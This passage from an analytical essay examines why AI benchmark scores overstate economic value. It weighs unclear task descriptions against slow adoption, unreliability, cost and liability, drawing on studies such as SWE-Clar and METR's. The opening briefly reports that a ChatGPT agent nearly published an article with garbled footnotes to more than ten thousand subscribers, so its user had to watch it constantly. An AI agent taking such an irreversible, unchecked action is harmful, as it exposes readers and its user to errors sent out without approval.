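Help doesn't always make the work usable, however. Epoch AI's writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article over two rounds. It added the missing graphs and links but introduced new problems, and the writer decided it would be easier to start from scratch. When he tried to have ChatGPT's agent publish an article, the agent at one point had the cursor over the button that would have sent a post with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. He had to keep watching it, so he could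 do little else.

Human intervention seems worthwhile when the fault in a model's output is small, easy to spot and easy to explain. A benchmark that scores such output as a failure may substantially understate the model's value. When a draft has dozens of minor faults, a person may save nothing by trying to fix it, so scoring it as a failure is about right.

### What the rival causes predict

If the difference between benchmark tasks and real work limits AI's economic effect, people using the same model should gain more on well-defined tasks than on poorly defined ones, and their gains should grow when someone supplies missing context.

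| Cause | What it predicts that the task difference does not |
|---|---|
| Slow adoption | The economic effect keeps growing even if no model improves, as more firms start using AI |
| Steps that AI doesn't do | Gains fade from one stage to the next, even if AI does its own part perfectly |
| Unreliability | Models fail unpredictably on complete, checkable tasks, and gains jump once people can stop checking |
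| Cost | Use rises when prices fall, with no change in the model or the work |
| Liability | Firms use AI less where they must answer for mistakes, even on otherwise identical tasks |

Becker suggests that people might need a model to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept its work without much checking. He offers this as a possible explanation and hasn't measured the threshold. If his estimate is roughly right, an improvement from 50% to 80% could look impressive on a benchmark but save less time than the last few points would.

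The low price of each answer makes the total cost easy to overlook. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A company that employs highly paid AI researchers may consider this a bargain, but the evening-class company wouldn't.

Predictions about liability are the hardest to test, because firms that face heavy liability also tend to do messy work. A hospital may be slow to use AI for diagnosis because doctors are liable for errors, or because patients' notes are incomplete. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar tasks under different legal rules.

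### Which evidence isolates the task difference

The cleanest evidence concerns missing information. SWE-Clar gave the same models the same software jobs with and without the full requirements. The models passed many more tasks with the full requirements, and differences in adoption, price or liability can't explain that gap. The comparison isolates the effect on whether a model succeeds, but it doesn't measure how much more an employer would earn, which also depends on the cost of obtaining the requirements.

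The evidence that answer keys distort measurements of models' abilities is nearly as clear. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests had scored, and they rejected about half of the changes that had passed. It is much less certain that answer keys also hold back those abilities. Developers may have put less effort into visual work because it is hard to score, but also because fewer customers were paying for it.

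No study isolates the effect of guaranteeing that a solution exists, because the open conjectures on which models fail lack this guarantee but are also unusually hard. For most paid work, we don't know how often clients ask for something impossible.

Slow adoption can't explain all of AI's limited economic effect, because Demirer and colleagues studied only people who had adopted AI, and those people's releases still grew much less than their code. It may explain a good deal of the flat figures for the whole economy, since most US firms told the Census Bureau they weren't using AI. Slow reorganisation could also explain part of the gap Demirer and colleagues found, because a developer who adopts an agent in an afternoon may work for a company that takes years to change its approval process.

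Their results are the best evidence that unautomated steps matter, but they can't show how many of those steps remain because the work is untidy and how many because nobody has reorganised it. Both reasons apply to the reviewers whose load doubled at the software company He and colleagues studied. They had to judge code without an answer key, and the company had added far more code-writing capacity than reviewers.

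Unreliability clearly has an effect of its own. In both SWE-Clar and the Remote Labor Index, models still failed many tasks after somebody had supplied the missing information. But unreliability also makes the lack of an answer key matter more, since an employer would not have to pay to check a model that was never wrong. Because the two causes amplify each other, there may be no definite answer to how much of the limited economic effect each one explains.

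The effects of cost and liability are mostly untested, because none of these studies varied the price of AI or the legal responsibility for its mistakes. METR's 2025 trial does show that AI can fail to save time even when the tools are free to the user.

An experiment could get closer to an answer by taking real jobs and randomly varying both whether the worker may use AI and whether the job arrives as the client first described it or as a cleaned brief. If AI saved 40% of the time on the cleaned jobs and 10% on the originals, the 30-point gap would measure how much of the time saving is lost to untidy descriptions, including the time someone would need to clean them up. METR's trial varied only AI use, and SWE-Clar varied only the description. Until someone varies both, any percentage for how much of AI's limited economic effect comes from the task difference would be a guess.
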